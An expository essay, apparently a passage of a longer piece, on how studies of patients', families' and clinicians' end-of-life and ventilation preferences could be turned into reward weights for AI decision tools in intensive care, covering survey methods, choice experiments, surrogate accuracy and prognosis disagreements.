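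An action doesn't always reveal weights. Someone who chooses the (0.4, 0.4) compromise has made a definite choice that no set of weights explains. Every policy that is consistent from state to state fits some reward, so finding a reward that fits a team's behaviour is weak evidence about its values. A reward that gave one point for doing whatever the team does would fit just as well.

Economists often infer preferences from choices, but Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the standard method assumes preferences are complete. The method therefore can't distinguish someone who preferred the option they chose from someone who found neither option better and just picked one.

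A transplant rule can give definite decisions even when the trade-off behind it is unsettled. Wang discusses a simulation of liver allocation in the United States in which researchers compared hundreds of rules. One ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once someone sets the penalty, the rule gives a single ranking for every liver, but that doesn't show that the penalty is correct. The simulation could identify rules that were worse than another on every measure, but the researchers left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

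Surveys can also hide the fact that people can't compare some options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that researchers usually collect preference data by making people choose one of two options, without letting them say they can't compare them. The preferences then look complete because respondents had to choose every time.

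A better test would let patients answer "neither" and repeat the question after slightly improving one option. If one extra hour of speech leads a patient to choose extubation today, the patient was close to indifferent, and any weights near the break-even point describe them well enough. If ten extra hours don't change the answer, a response to the original forced choice may have been nearly arbitrary, and a precise weight calculated from it would reflect the survey's format more than the patient's values.

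## What do patients say they would trade?

Researchers have mostly asked patients about trades much larger than two days on a ventilator, such as how a lasting condition compares with death, or how many months of life they would give up to make the rest better. The answers help show which outcomes belong in a reward, but turning them into weights requires several more assumptions.

### Conditions compared with death

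In 2015 and 2016, Emily Rubin and colleagues interviewed 180 inpatients aged 60 or older at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. The patients had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. They rated a series of health states on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". Rubin describes the method in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a blog post for CHIBE, a behavioural economics centre at the university.

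HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that 121 patients (67.2%) considered needing a breathing machine to live equal to or worse than death. For incontinence the figure was 124 (68.9%), and for needing round-the-clock care it was 97 (53.9%). But more than 70% thought life in a wheelchair was somewhat or much better than death.

The question was about relying on a machine to live, so someone who gave the lowest rating might still accept two weeks of ventilation to recover. The scale also doesn't record how much worse than death a condition is. The Pennsylvania Gazette reports that none of the patients had a limit on life-sustaining treatment in their medical record. Either many of them would in practice have accepted what they rated so low, or nobody had asked them whether they wanted a limit.

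Patients seem to care more about the result of treatment than about how unpleasant it is. *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients* (Fried and colleagues, 2002) reports on 226 people aged 60 or over with cancer, heart failure or lung disease. The researchers asked them whether they would accept a treatment if they would otherwise die. Nearly all (98.7%) would accept an easy treatment that returned them to their current health. Of these, 11.2% would refuse if the treatment meant a long hospital stay, many tests and invasive procedures, 74.4% would refuse if it left them with severe physical impairment, and 88.8% would refuse if it left them with severe cognitive impairment.

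Fried and colleagues then made the outcomes uncertain. Fewer people chose treatment as the risk of a bad outcome rose, and a risk of impairment led more of them to decline treatment than a risk of death did. Among the ventilation rewards described earlier, only the one Roggeveen and colleagues used comes close to counting impairment, because it includes where the patient goes after leaving hospital.

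People who have never been critically ill give similar answers. Muscedere, Lamontagne and colleagues (2015), in *Patient preferences for outcomes in critical care trials (OPTICS)*, asked 31 members of the public, with an average age of 72, to rank 11 outcomes that a trial might measure. They ranked permanent brain dysfunction, quality of life and long-term institutional care highest, and length of hospital stay, death after a prolonged illness and delirium lowest.

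Of the 27 who answered the questions about trade-offs, 24 would accept a treatment that raised mortality but gave survivors a better quality of life. Sixteen would refuse one that raised survival but lowered quality of life. If the same 27 people answered both questions, at least eight would give up some survival for quality of life but wouldn't refuse the opposite trade. These answers can be consistent, because the questions didn't specify how many deaths or how much quality of life was at stake, but they don't show how much survival patients would give up for a given gain in quality of life.

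### How much life for how much comfort?

A time trade-off measures how much time a patient would give up for better health. Pallimed's *Changing treatment preferences in CHF* (2009) describes one for patients with heart failure. The interviewer offers two years in the patient's current health or slightly less time in excellent health, then adjusts the second option until the patient finds them equal. If 12 months in excellent health are as good as 24 in current health, current health scores 12/24 = 0.5. In this study, 40% of patients would give up essentially no time and 28% would give up nearly the whole two years, so an average would describe few of them.

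In a study published in 2020, Rubin and colleagues asked 180 seriously ill patients, probably the same ones, a similar question about dying in intensive care. According to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises medical research, 58% had already been in intensive care. Becker's Hospital Review's *Seriously ill patients prefer shorter life to death in ICU, study finds* describes a choice between five more years of life, ending in intensive care after three weeks on a ventilator, and four more years, ending at home with pain medication as needed. Of the patients, 86% chose the shorter life, and about 11% would give up no time at all.

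Giving up a year of life to avoid three weeks on the ventilator means trading about 17 days of life for each ventilated day avoided. In the invented choice, extubating today spares a survivor two ventilated days, worth about 35 days of life at this rate. It also raises the risk of death by one percentage point, an expected loss of about 18 days if the patient would otherwise live five years. Leaving reintubations aside, extubating today would be better.

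But the rate almost certainly overstates how bad a ventilated day is for someone who is likely to recover, because the three weeks in the survey ended in death and achieved nothing. The options also differed in where the patient died, so respondents gave up some of the year in order to die at home.

Bryce, Loewenstein and colleagues (2004), in *Quality of Death*, separated some of these elements. They asked 104 people in Pittsburgh, with an average age of 34, to compare hypothetical men who each lived 80 healthy years and then died after 30 days in intensive care. The first man was in pain, had no control over his surroundings and no say in his treatment, and his family got no support. The other men each had better care in one of these four respects or in all of them. Participants could shorten the better-treated man's healthy life until the two lives seemed equally good.

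| Improvement in the last 30 days | Median healthy life given up |
|---|---|
| Pain relief | 7.7 months |
| Control over surroundings | 7.7 months |
| A say in treatment | 7.7 months |
| Support for the family | 7.2 months |
| All four | 8.3 months |

Under a QALY score, improving 30 days can never be worth more than 30 days of full health, but these participants valued one improvement at nearly eight times that. This supports the earlier complaint that QALYs give too little weight to what happens during an intensive care stay, at least when the stay ends in death.

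The last row is harder to explain, because if the numbers were weights, all four improvements together should be worth far more than one. Medians don't have to add up, and among participants willing to trade, the figure rose from about 10 months for one improvement to 24 for all four. But many people may have been saying that a decent death matters, then choosing an amount of time that seemed large enough. A quarter of the participants refused to shorten the healthy life in any comparison.

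### Four groups and one average

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers infer weights from repeated choices, so respondents don't have to name an amount. *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness* (Kenny, Street and Hall, 2025) surveyed 1,502 Australian adults. Each of 15 questions showed three people who had died of cancer, one after palliative care (care aimed at comfort) and two after chemotherapy. A chart showed how many months each person had spent in hospital and how many at home, able to do all, some or none of their usual activities. Respondents chose whose last months had gone best.

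The analysis gives each feature a weight and adds the weights into a score for each option. With two options A and B,

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A)).

Kenny and colleagues let the weights differ between groups and found four groups with distinct preferences. The last column below applies each group's weights to two options that are identical except that one includes two more months of life at home, during which the patient can't do any usual activities. Equal scores would give 50%.

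| Group | Share of the four groups | Would choose the two extra months |
|---|---|---|
| Longest survival | 33.5% | 75% |
| Quality of life | 26.1% | 44% |
| Palliative care | 22.5% | 23% |
| Active treatment | 17.9% | 48% |

Averaging the four groups' weights in proportion to group size gives almost exactly zero, which predicts that choices would split 50-50. A reward using that average would treat two months of complete incapacity as neither good nor bad, although the largest group clearly wants those months and the palliative care group clearly doesn't. The average is crude because the groups' scores may not be on quite the same scale, but rescaling them would not remove the disagreement.

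Within a group, the weights can give a usable estimate of how much of one outcome patients would trade for another. The quality-of-life group valued four extra months with full activity about as much as eight with partial activity. This group also favoured palliative care more often when the patient was older, whereas age made no clear difference in the palliative care group.

A fifth group of 432 people seemed to answer at random. A model with nine groups fitted the data better, but Kenny and colleagues chose five because they were easier to interpret. Respondents judged other people's completed lives, so their answers may not predict what they would choose for themselves before knowing the outcome.

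Choice experiments can also produce more specific rates at which patients would trade one outcome for another. In *Understanding what matters to metastatic castration‐resistant prostate cancer (mCRPC) patients*, 160 men with advanced cancer would on average give up 4.6 months of survival to go from severe fatigue to none, and 3.1 months to go from severe nausea to none. Some wouldn't compromise on their top priority at all. A similar experiment could measure how patients weigh reintubation, days of speech and small differences in the risk of death, but none of the studies described here did so.

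### What survivors remember

People who have been through intensive care know what the options are like. For *Intensive care decision‐making, survival and dying well*, Donaldson, Keywood and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 of them, nearly all in the UK. Of the 25 who filled in a memory questionnaire, 19 remembered being anxious or frightened, 19 had hallucinated and 14 remembered a breathing tube. One had believed that the intensive care staff were torturing them for a government organisation. Another still had flashbacks to being unable to breathe. Some also remembered feeling safe, and many praised the staff.

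Being unable to speak made other things worse. A patient in *Exploring the Experience of Patients Who Received Mechanical Ventilation Support*, a study of 15 people in Jordan, tried to call out to a brother, who heard nothing and left. The patient thought the brother had abandoned them. One of the British survivors said that failing to get a message across would have been "horrendous" if it had been their last chance to say anything.

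Thirst is also common. *Prevalence, risk factors, and treatment methods of thirst in critically ill patients* cites earlier studies that found it in 40–70% of severely ill patients. In *Post‐Extubation Recall of Thirst During Mechanical Ventilation Among Intensive Care Unit Patients*, former patients thought staff had mistaken their thirst for anxiety or agitation. If they were right, staff may have recorded only agitation and a dose of sedative. Yet thirst is often cheap to relieve. The review *Thirst in ICU Patients* reports that most of the treatments researchers have tested, such as cold water sprays, mouth swabs and lip moisturiser, reduced it. A hospital can offer these without first deciding how to weigh thirst against survival.

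Patients can feel breathless even when a ventilator is breathing for them. *Breathlessness assessment, management and impact in the intensive care unit* reports an average prevalence of 49% in patients on invasive ventilation, with studies ranging from 34% to 66%. Staff measure breathlessness by asking patients to give a number or mark a point on a line.

A hospital could record scores on such scales several times a day, but they measure how intense an experience is, not how much the patient would give up for relief. A patient who rates thirst at 8 and breathlessness at 4 may still want help with breathing first. Ratings of importance have a similar problem, because patients can give every value the top score, while a weaning decision requires putting some values ahead of others. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, 810 Canadian patients rated values that might guide their care, and the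 median was 10 out of 10 for being comfortable, for having more time with family and for not prolonging death.

### From a survivor's answer to a weight

Donaldson and colleagues also asked what chance of survival would make people willing to go through intensive care again. The median answer was 30%. The middle half of answers ran from 5% to 50%, and the range was 1% to 90%, excluding one person who was unwilling at any odds.

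These answers can be turned into weights, with some strong assumptions. Suppose that death without treatment scores 0, surviving is worth V, and the stay costs the patient B whether or not they survive. Treatment with a survival chance of p is just acceptable when

pV = B, so V = B/p.

The typical participant had spent three to four weeks in intensive care. If the stay lasts 25 days and each day is equally bad, B is 25 days and V is 25/p. V then serves as L, the penalty for a death, measured in ventilated days.

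| Lowest acceptable chance of survival | Implied penalty for a death | Invented choice, leaving reintubations aside |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 days | Wait |
| 5% | 500 days | Wait |
| 30% | 83 days | Extubate today |
| 50% | 50 days | Extubate today |
| 90% | 28 days | Extubate today |

If we leave out reintubations, the earlier inequality L + 8R < 164 favours extubating today when a death counts as less bad than 164 ventilated days. The advice therefore changes at an answer of 25/164, or about 15%, which is well inside the middle half of the answers. Even if every figure in the table were exact, some survivors' answers would favour extubating today and others would not.

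The figures are also inexact. Someone who asks for a 50% chance may be thinking about disability afterwards or about dying badly, as well as about the stay itself. The last days before extubation may be easier or harder than the first. Donaldson and colleagues cite an earlier study of people over 65, in which most patients couldn't say what outcome would make intensive care acceptable. People who died in intensive care couldn't take part in either study.

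One survivor, a 43-year-old firefighter, said he would not repeat his five or six days for any amount of money. He also said he would go through everything again for a one-in-a-hundred chance of seeing his sons. Both statements are credible. He expected a contented 65-year-old to ask for better odds.

### Answers that move

For *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026) had 21 Australians talk through their choices to learn how they made them. Almost half preferred a short time in very poor health to immediate death, but also preferred a shorter time in that state to a longer one. They could "soldier on" up to a limit, which ranged from three months to two years.

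A fixed score per day can't represent this preference. If each day is rated better than death, more days are always better, and if each is rated worse, even one day is worse than dying at once. Such a limit could explain why someone would accept a week of ventilation but reject permanent ventilation.

Small changes in wording also affected people's reasoning. The survey gave a heart attack as an example cause of immediate death, which some found frightening and others found appealingly quick. One participant preferred three years in the worst possible health to immediate death when thinking about family, but preferred immediate death to six months in somewhat better health when thinking about how clean a heart attack would be. This participant was paying attention, though researchers often remove inconsistent answers as careless.

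The default option on a form can strongly affect what patients choose. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, Chinese patients with advanced cancer completed an advance directive, a document that records a person's wishes for future care. Life extension was chosen by 66.0% of patients when it was preselected, compared with 32.6% when comfort was preselected. The paper concludes that the patients had no strong preferences about treatment at the end of life.

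Asking patients to think more carefully may not settle what they would trade. The randomised trial *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* encouraged some seriously ill patients to deliberate and made others answer intuitively. The groups made similar choices in all four scenarios. The quick answers may already have reflected what the patients wanted, or deliberation alone may not have helped them imagine an unfamiliar state.

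Patients also change their minds. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional interview.

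That measure counts a patient as unstable after a single change, so it tends to rise with the number of interviews. If people had a 10% chance of switching from one interview to the next, 47% would switch at least once over seven interviews. Some of the switching may therefore be noise from people who were close to indifferent. But not all of the changes are random, since several studies linked them to depression, hopelessness, a recent hospital stay or a poor understanding of the prognosis.

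Healthier groups and broader questions can give steadier results. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, found that 700 of 5,646 older Americans (12%) changed whether their living will limited treatment over eight years. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for six months after an illness. Most of them consistently rated comfort, independence, quality of life, staying out of hospital and supporting those close to them as important, while only 32–43% rated extending life as important. A reward could include such goals with some confidence, but knowing that comfort still matters to someone doesn't establish how much weight to give it relative to survival.

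### Misjudging what one can bear

Most of the patients Rubin and colleagues interviewed had not experienced the conditions they were rating. Rubin warns that people asked about a single impairment tend to focus on it and forget the rest of life, and that they may adapt to things they expected to find intolerable.

*Quality of life and life satisfaction are severely impaired in patients* reports a small study at one centre of patients who had failed to wean and depended on long-term invasive ventilation. One-third would have preferred to die. That is still a large share, but it is half the share of Rubin's patients who rated life on a breathing machine as no better than death. The ventilated patients may have adapted, but selection could also explain the difference, because the study didn't include people who had refused long-term ventilation. Patients in the study complained mainly of problems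 such as immobility, dependence on others and difficulty communicating.

Weights taken from the public could also be wrong in the other direction, with permanent disability counting for too much and a delirious week for too little. Members of the public in the OPTICS pilot put delirium among the three least important outcomes, but delusions and hallucinations were among the experiences that British survivors remembered most. One survivor had expected sedation to be like a general anaesthetic.

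### A score below death

Some patients' answers imply that a condition is worse than death. Suppose a patient would give up a year of life to avoid one month of complications from intubation. If a month in their current health scores 1 and death scores 0, the month of complications must score −11, because replacing an ordinary month with it is as bad as losing 12 months of life. *A theoretical decision model to help inform advance directive discussions for patients* used scores like this to advise hypothetical patients with chronic lung disease. For mild disease, the model recommended an order against intubation if the patient would give up at least a year to avoid such a month. For severe disease, it recommended the order to nearly everyone except patients who would give up less than three weeks.

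Many treatment rewards cannot score any outcome below death. The AI Clinician's reward counted only survival, so a patient who could never come off the ventilator scored the same as one who walked home. Counting ventilator-free days gives permanent ventilation the same score as death.

Consider a patient with a 10% chance of recovery and a 90% chance of permanent dependence on a ventilator. Let recovery score 100, death 0 and permanent dependence v. Continuing treatment scores

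0.1 × 100 + 0.9v = 10 + 0.9v.

If v can't fall below zero, continuing always scores at least 10 and the program always recommends it. If the patient's own value for v is −20, continuing scores −8 and stopping is better. The better choice changes at v = −11. The 67.2% in Rubin's survey doesn't show whether most patients' values are below −11, because it includes people who rated the condition equal to death, for whom v is 0 and continuing is still better.

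Letting scores go below zero creates a different danger. The reward is now higher if this patient dies, so the program may favour extubating someone too weak to breathe. Some rewards could have this effect by accident. If a reward subtracts 1 for each ventilated day and 100 for a death, dying now scores higher than spending more than 100 further days on the ventilator.

Scoring permanent ventilation too low is also harder to correct than scoring it too high, because a patient who would have adapted may already be dead. If the score is too high, the patient may spend weeks in a state they hate, but they or their family can still ask to stop.

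## How far apart are clinicians, patients and families?

Two people can disagree about extubating today because they expect different results or because they care about different things. In the inequality L + 8R < 164, the penalties L and R express values, while the one extra death, the eight reintubations and the 164 ventilated days are forecasts.

Suppose a doctor and a patient's daughter would both use L = 100 and R = 5. The left side is 140 under the doctor's forecast, so the doctor would extubate today. The daughter believes extubating today would cause three extra deaths per 100 patients, rather than the one the doctor forecasts. For her, the left side is 340 and the right side is about 172, so she would wait.

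The doctor and the daughter use the same weights, so a reward with different weights would not help them. They need to talk about the evidence. But if the daughter accepted the doctor's forecast and thought a death should count for 200 days, no evidence would settle the matter, and they would need different rewards.

### How choices become weights

A discrete choice experiment, the method Kenny and colleagues used in their cancer survey, gives all respondents the same odds in the question, so their answers don't differ because of different forecasts. Researchers pick the features that might matter, such as the risk of death and the length of treatment, and give each a few levels. Software combines the levels into imaginary cases so that no two features vary together. If every old patient were also frail, researchers couldn't tell whether age or frailty had influenced the respondents. A statistical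 model then finds the feature weights that make the respondents' choices most likely.

The ratio of two weights gives an exchange rate between outcomes, while a single weight means little by itself. Suppose that in an experiment on extubation, each extra day on the ventilator lowered an option's score by 0.10, each extra percentage point of risk of death by 0.12, and each extra point of risk of reintubation by 0.01. One point of risk of death would count as much as 1.2 days, so a death would count as much as 120 days (L) and a reintubation as much as 10 (R). Then L + 8R = 200, and a team using these weights should wait. Scaling from one point of risk to a whole death assumes that 100 points count 100 times as much as one, which may not hold.

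### Staff and the public

Experiments with intensive care staff have examined a bigger decision, whether to continue life-sustaining treatment at all. In *Intensive care doctors and nurses personal preferences for Intensive Care*, Anstey, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) asked 233 doctors and 747 nurses from 13 Australian units to imagine themselves as the patient and choose between continuing treatment and stopping it. For each feature, the table shows the factor by which the worst level, compared with the best, multiplied the odds of stopping (the probability of stopping divided by the probability of continuing).

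| Change in the imagined case | Odds of stopping multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Seven more weeks of treatment instead of one | 1.7 |
| 80% risk of death instead of 20% | 1.9 |
| 80% risk of problems with memory and concentration instead of 20% | 3.8 |
| 80% risk of needing help with care instead of 20% | 4.0 |
| 80% risk of living in residential care instead of 20% | 6.1 |

With every feature at its best level, the odds of stopping were 0.12, so about 11% would stop. Raising only the risk of death to 80% increases that to about 19%, and raising only the risk of residential care to 80% increases it to about 42%. Each weight is the logarithm of the number that multiplies the odds, so the rise in the risk of residential care counted about 2.7 times as much as the same rise in the risk of death. Taken literally, this means staff thought living in residential care was worse than being dead, though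 they may have read a high risk of it as a sign of general decline.

In an almost identical survey of 984 members of the Australian public, the same rise in the risk of residential care multiplied the odds of stopping treatment by 2.1, much less than among staff. The public was more likely than staff to stop when the outlook was good, and less likely when it was poor.

This pattern could come from a real difference in values, but careless answers could also produce it. Someone who answers at random chooses to stop treatment half the time whatever the outlook, which is too often when the outlook is good and too rarely when it is worst. If 29% of the public had answered at random, as seemed to happen in the cancer survey, and the rest had chosen as the staff did, the multiplier would have fallen from 6.1 to about 2.8. The gap between six and two is therefore weak evidence that the public minds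 residential care less than staff do. Both groups gave most weight to regaining independence.

Anstey and colleagues also asked staff what their own unit would probably do for a patient in the same condition. In 27% of nurses' responses and 23% of doctors', staff expected the unit to continue aggressive treatment that they would refuse for themselves. In only 4% and 7%, they wanted treatment that they thought the unit would probably stop. Staff might be respecting patients and families who want more treatment than the staff would. But in the survey *When is it considered reasonable to start a risky and uncomfortable treatment*, some respondents required different chances of survival for themselves, for their relatives and for patients. A clinician asked for weights may therefore need to know whose treatment the weights are for.

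Female staff had 38% higher odds of stopping treatment than male staff, and staff with children under five had 42% lower odds than other staff. A small panel setting a reward's weights could therefore choose different weights if two or three of its members were replaced.

The groups seem to agree more when asked only which outcomes matter. In *International Survey to Establish Prioritized Outcomes for Trials*, Evangelidis, Tong and colleagues (2020) asked 9,289 people in 111 countries to rate 25 outcomes of COVID-19 from 1 to 9. Patients and their relatives, health professionals, and the public all gave their four highest average ratings to death, respiratory failure, pneumonia and organ failure. Death averaged 8.2 among patients and relatives and 8.4 among professionals.

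Respondents also picked the most and least important outcomes from sets of six, so they couldn't give every outcome a top score. On the scale derived from those picks, death scored 7.5 among patients and relatives, 8.3 among the public and 9.0 among professionals. Patients and relatives still ranked death first, but by a smaller margin over symptoms than professionals did, and they cared more about fatigue, chest pain and muscle pain.

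Even this survey may understate the differences, because 28% of the patients and relatives were also clinicians and only 13 of the 590 patients had been on a ventilator.

### Doctors who disagree with each other

Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, studied doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals. They invited 75 doctors and got complete answers from 36, 26 of them specialists and 10 fellows still training in intensive care. For each of 25 invented patients, each doctor chose to continue life-sustaining treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. The cases varied in 12 features, including age, frailty, the organ damage expected afterwards, and whether the patient or family would accept future disability.

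The model turns scores into probabilities as in the cancer survey, but with three options instead of two. Withdrawal always scores 0. One example patient is 70 and slightly frail, had more than five years to live before this illness, and is not improving. Suffering is limited, and the doctors expect mild heart trouble, moderate lung damage and some neurological disability. With the published weights, continuing scores about 1.85 and a trial about 1.38. If the family says that future disability would most likely be unacceptable, the scores fall to about −1.44 and −0.56.

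| Patient's or family's view of future disability | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly acceptable | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Most likely unacceptable | 13% | 32% | 55% |

In the choice between continuing and withdrawing, that answer counted about as much as a 27-year difference in age. But even when doctors knew the answer and had the same facts, the model predicts they would split three ways.

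The expected length of the remaining stay had no clear effect on the doctors' decisions, although the cases contrasted a couple of weeks with a couple of months. Many ventilation rewards are built around time on the ventilator, and these doctors may still care about it when deciding whether to extubate. Thoral and colleagues suggest that doctors discount estimates of length of stay because they know how unreliable they are. If so, the lack of effect reflects doubt about the facts.

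The weights differed significantly between specialists and fellows (p < 0.0001) but not between the two hospitals (p = 0.37). Frailty was the only feature whose weight, taken alone, clearly differed between specialists and fellows. Each step up in frailty lowered the score for continuing by 3.1 among fellows and 0.7 among specialists.

Neither result is firm. The two hospitals were in the same city and under the same laws, so comparing them is a weak test of whether hospitals differ. The fellows' weights were larger than the specialists' on nearly every feature, which would happen if the fellows applied their views more consistently from case to case. There were only ten fellows, so a few unusual people could account for much of the remaining difference.

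Averages can also hide large differences in how doctors decide. In *U.K. Intensivists’ Preferences for Patient Admission to ICU*, Bassford, Krucien and colleagues (2019) showed 303 senior doctors 12 pairs of patients each and asked which patient in each pair they would admit to intensive care. Overall, age had the most influence, at 24% of the total weight. The family's views accounted for 20%, the severity of other long-term illness for 18%, and the severity of the acute illness for only 7.5%. The odds of admission were 12 times as high for a 39-year-old as for an 89-year-old.

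These percentages depend on the range of cases. Age would have looked less important if the oldest patient had been 60. But all the doctors saw the same range, so their differences from one another are more informative. Bassford and colleagues fitted a model that sorts respondents into groups, each with its own weights, and found four patterns:

- 33% decided mainly by age;
- 31% gave age extra weight but used the other features too;
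- 18% decided mainly by what the family wanted;
- 17% weighed all eight features about equally.

As with the groups in the cancer survey, an average of these weights would describe few of the doctors well.

It is less clear that the four groups hold different values. Doctors who decide by age may think a younger patient has more to gain, or they may use age to guess who will recover. Bassford and colleagues raise the second possibility and suspect that doctors keep relying on age even when better information is available. If these doctors are using age to predict recovery, showing them a reliable forecast might change their choices without changing their values.

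Variation in real practice raises similar doubts. *Burying our mistakes*, a paper on severe brain injury, cites a study in which the share of patients whose treatment doctors withdrew within three days of admission ranged from 30% to over 90%. Differences between the patients may explain part of that range. The paper also reports that one of the best predictors of withdrawal is the doctor's belief that severe disability is likely, and that doctors tend to be too pessimistic about this. An overly pessimistic doctor could share a family's view of disability exactly and still stop treatment that the family would have continued. Anstey and colleagues cite Canadian research in which the clinician's experience and the size of the unit predicted withdrawal as well as the patient's characteristics did.

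### How well do families know what patients want?

When a patient can't communicate, a surrogate usually has to decide for them. Under the substituted judgment standard, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test how well surrogates can do this by asking patients what they would want in imagined situations and separately asking their surrogates to predict the answers.

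*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a systematic review of 16 studies that compared patients' treatment choices with their surrogates' predictions. The review covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers, and more than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than relatives assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference.

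More recent work gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found that surrogates had a median accuracy of 71% across studies, ranging from 33% to 100%. One of those studies did find that surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences, so it is still unclear whether these discussions help. *I Wish I Knew* reports that discussion seems mainly to reduce the number of surrogates who say they don't know.

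Raw accuracy can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a stroke that doctors could treat with a clot-dissolving drug. Patient and surrogate gave the same answer in 96% of pairs. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so predicting yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

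Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Since 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes, chance alone would produce agreement in 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of pairs. Observed agreement was 96.0%, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the other scenarios, kappa was as low as −0.02. The surrogates mostly knew what people in general want and little about how their own relative differed.

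Some errors come from the surrogates' own attitudes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that partners wanted to respect each other's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own, and that some mistakes may reflect a different attitude to risk. Other surrogates may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It is also unfair to expect perfect accuracy from surrogates, since many patients change their own answers from one interview to the next.

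### Two forecasts for one patient

Families and doctors also often disagree about a patient's prognosis. White, Ernecoff and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis*, studied 174 patients in San Francisco who were on their fifth day of ventilation and could not make decisions. Doctors and 229 surrogates separately estimated the patient's chance of leaving hospital alive. In 53% of cases their estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points, and the surrogate was usually more hopeful.

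The researchers also asked each surrogate to guess the doctor's estimate, which let them separate misunderstanding from a difference in belief. Suppose the doctor thinks the chance is 30%, the daughter thinks the doctor would say 50%, and her own estimate is 80%. She has misunderstood the doctor by 20 points and disagrees with what she thinks the doctor believes by another 30. Both occurred in 28% of all cases, misunderstanding alone in 17%, and a difference in belief alone in 3%.

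Doctors predicted survival more accurately than surrogates did. Given one patient who survived and one who died, doctors had rated the survivor's chances higher about 83% of the time, compared with 74% for surrogates. But better information would not have removed all the surrogates' optimism. Of 71 hopeful surrogates who gave reasons, 34 said that staying positive would help the patient or themselves, 24 thought the patient had strengths that the doctor didn't know about, and 19 gave religious reasons. If a daughter says 80% because she feels she owes her father hope, her answer is not purely a forecast.

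Kiker, Rutz Voumard and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis*, used the same method for 193 patients with severe brain injury, asking doctors and families how likely the patient was to be living independently after six months. Their estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points for 61% of patients. Among cases with complete answers, families put the chance at 54% on average and thought the doctor would say 42%, while doctors said 33%. So about 9 points of the average 21-point gap came from families misunderstanding the doctor's estimate, and 12 from families disagreeing with what they thought the doctor believed.

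Doctors had trouble distinguishing families who misunderstood the prognosis from those who were more hopeful about it. When doctors rated a family's understanding as poor, the family was more likely to hold a more hopeful belief, but not significantly more likely to have misunderstood. Nurses' ratings did track misunderstanding. A doctor who mistakes hope for misunderstanding may repeat a prognosis the family already understands.

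Few studies measure forecasts and goals separately, but *Differences in Predictions for Survival and Expectations for Goals of Care* (Douglas, Daly and Lipson, 2017) did so for 264 patients in Cleveland. The researchers asked doctors and families to predict whether the patient would be alive in three months and to rate what mattered most at that moment, from 0 (comfort and quality of life) to 100 (survival). They counted a difference of more than 40 points as a disagreement about goals. About 36% of doctor-family pairs disagreed about goals in the patient's first days in intensive care, and 55% disagreed by around day 15.

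When a family and doctor disagreed, the family leaned further towards survival only slightly more than half the time. Over the two weeks, families' goals changed little, while doctors' goals moved about 11 points towards comfort.

That shift does not necessarily mean that the doctors' values changed. Someone who would always accept a month of discomfort for a 30% chance of recovery, but not for a 5% chance, will switch from prioritizing survival to prioritizing comfort as the outlook worsens. Families who expected survival also gave it higher priority, at least early on. Answers about what matters most "right now" reflect both a person's weights and their forecast, as do most records of what families asked for. To measure the weights alone, a researcher has to fix the forecast, as a discrete choice experiment does, or ask what the person would want with a 30% chance of recovery and then with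 a 5% chance.

These disagreements affect care. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which, in about a third of cases, clinicians disagreed with patients or surrogates about whether treatment was appropriate. *When is it considered reasonable* links such disputes to different views of the prognosis. In *Assessment of Discordance Between Surrogate Care Goals and Medical Treatment*, 169 of 363 incapacitated patients received at least one treatment that conflicted with their surrogate's goals, and ten of them received cardiopulmonary resuscitation.

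### Can a model predict a patient's wishes?

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most people never write down their wishes, and that written instructions often don't fit the situation that arises. Surrogates guess patients' wishes only moderately well, so some ethicists have proposed using a statistical model to help. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits the main proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler, who suggested in 2014 that researchers survey many people about their circumstances and treatment preferences, then use the correlations to predict what an incapacitated patient would want.

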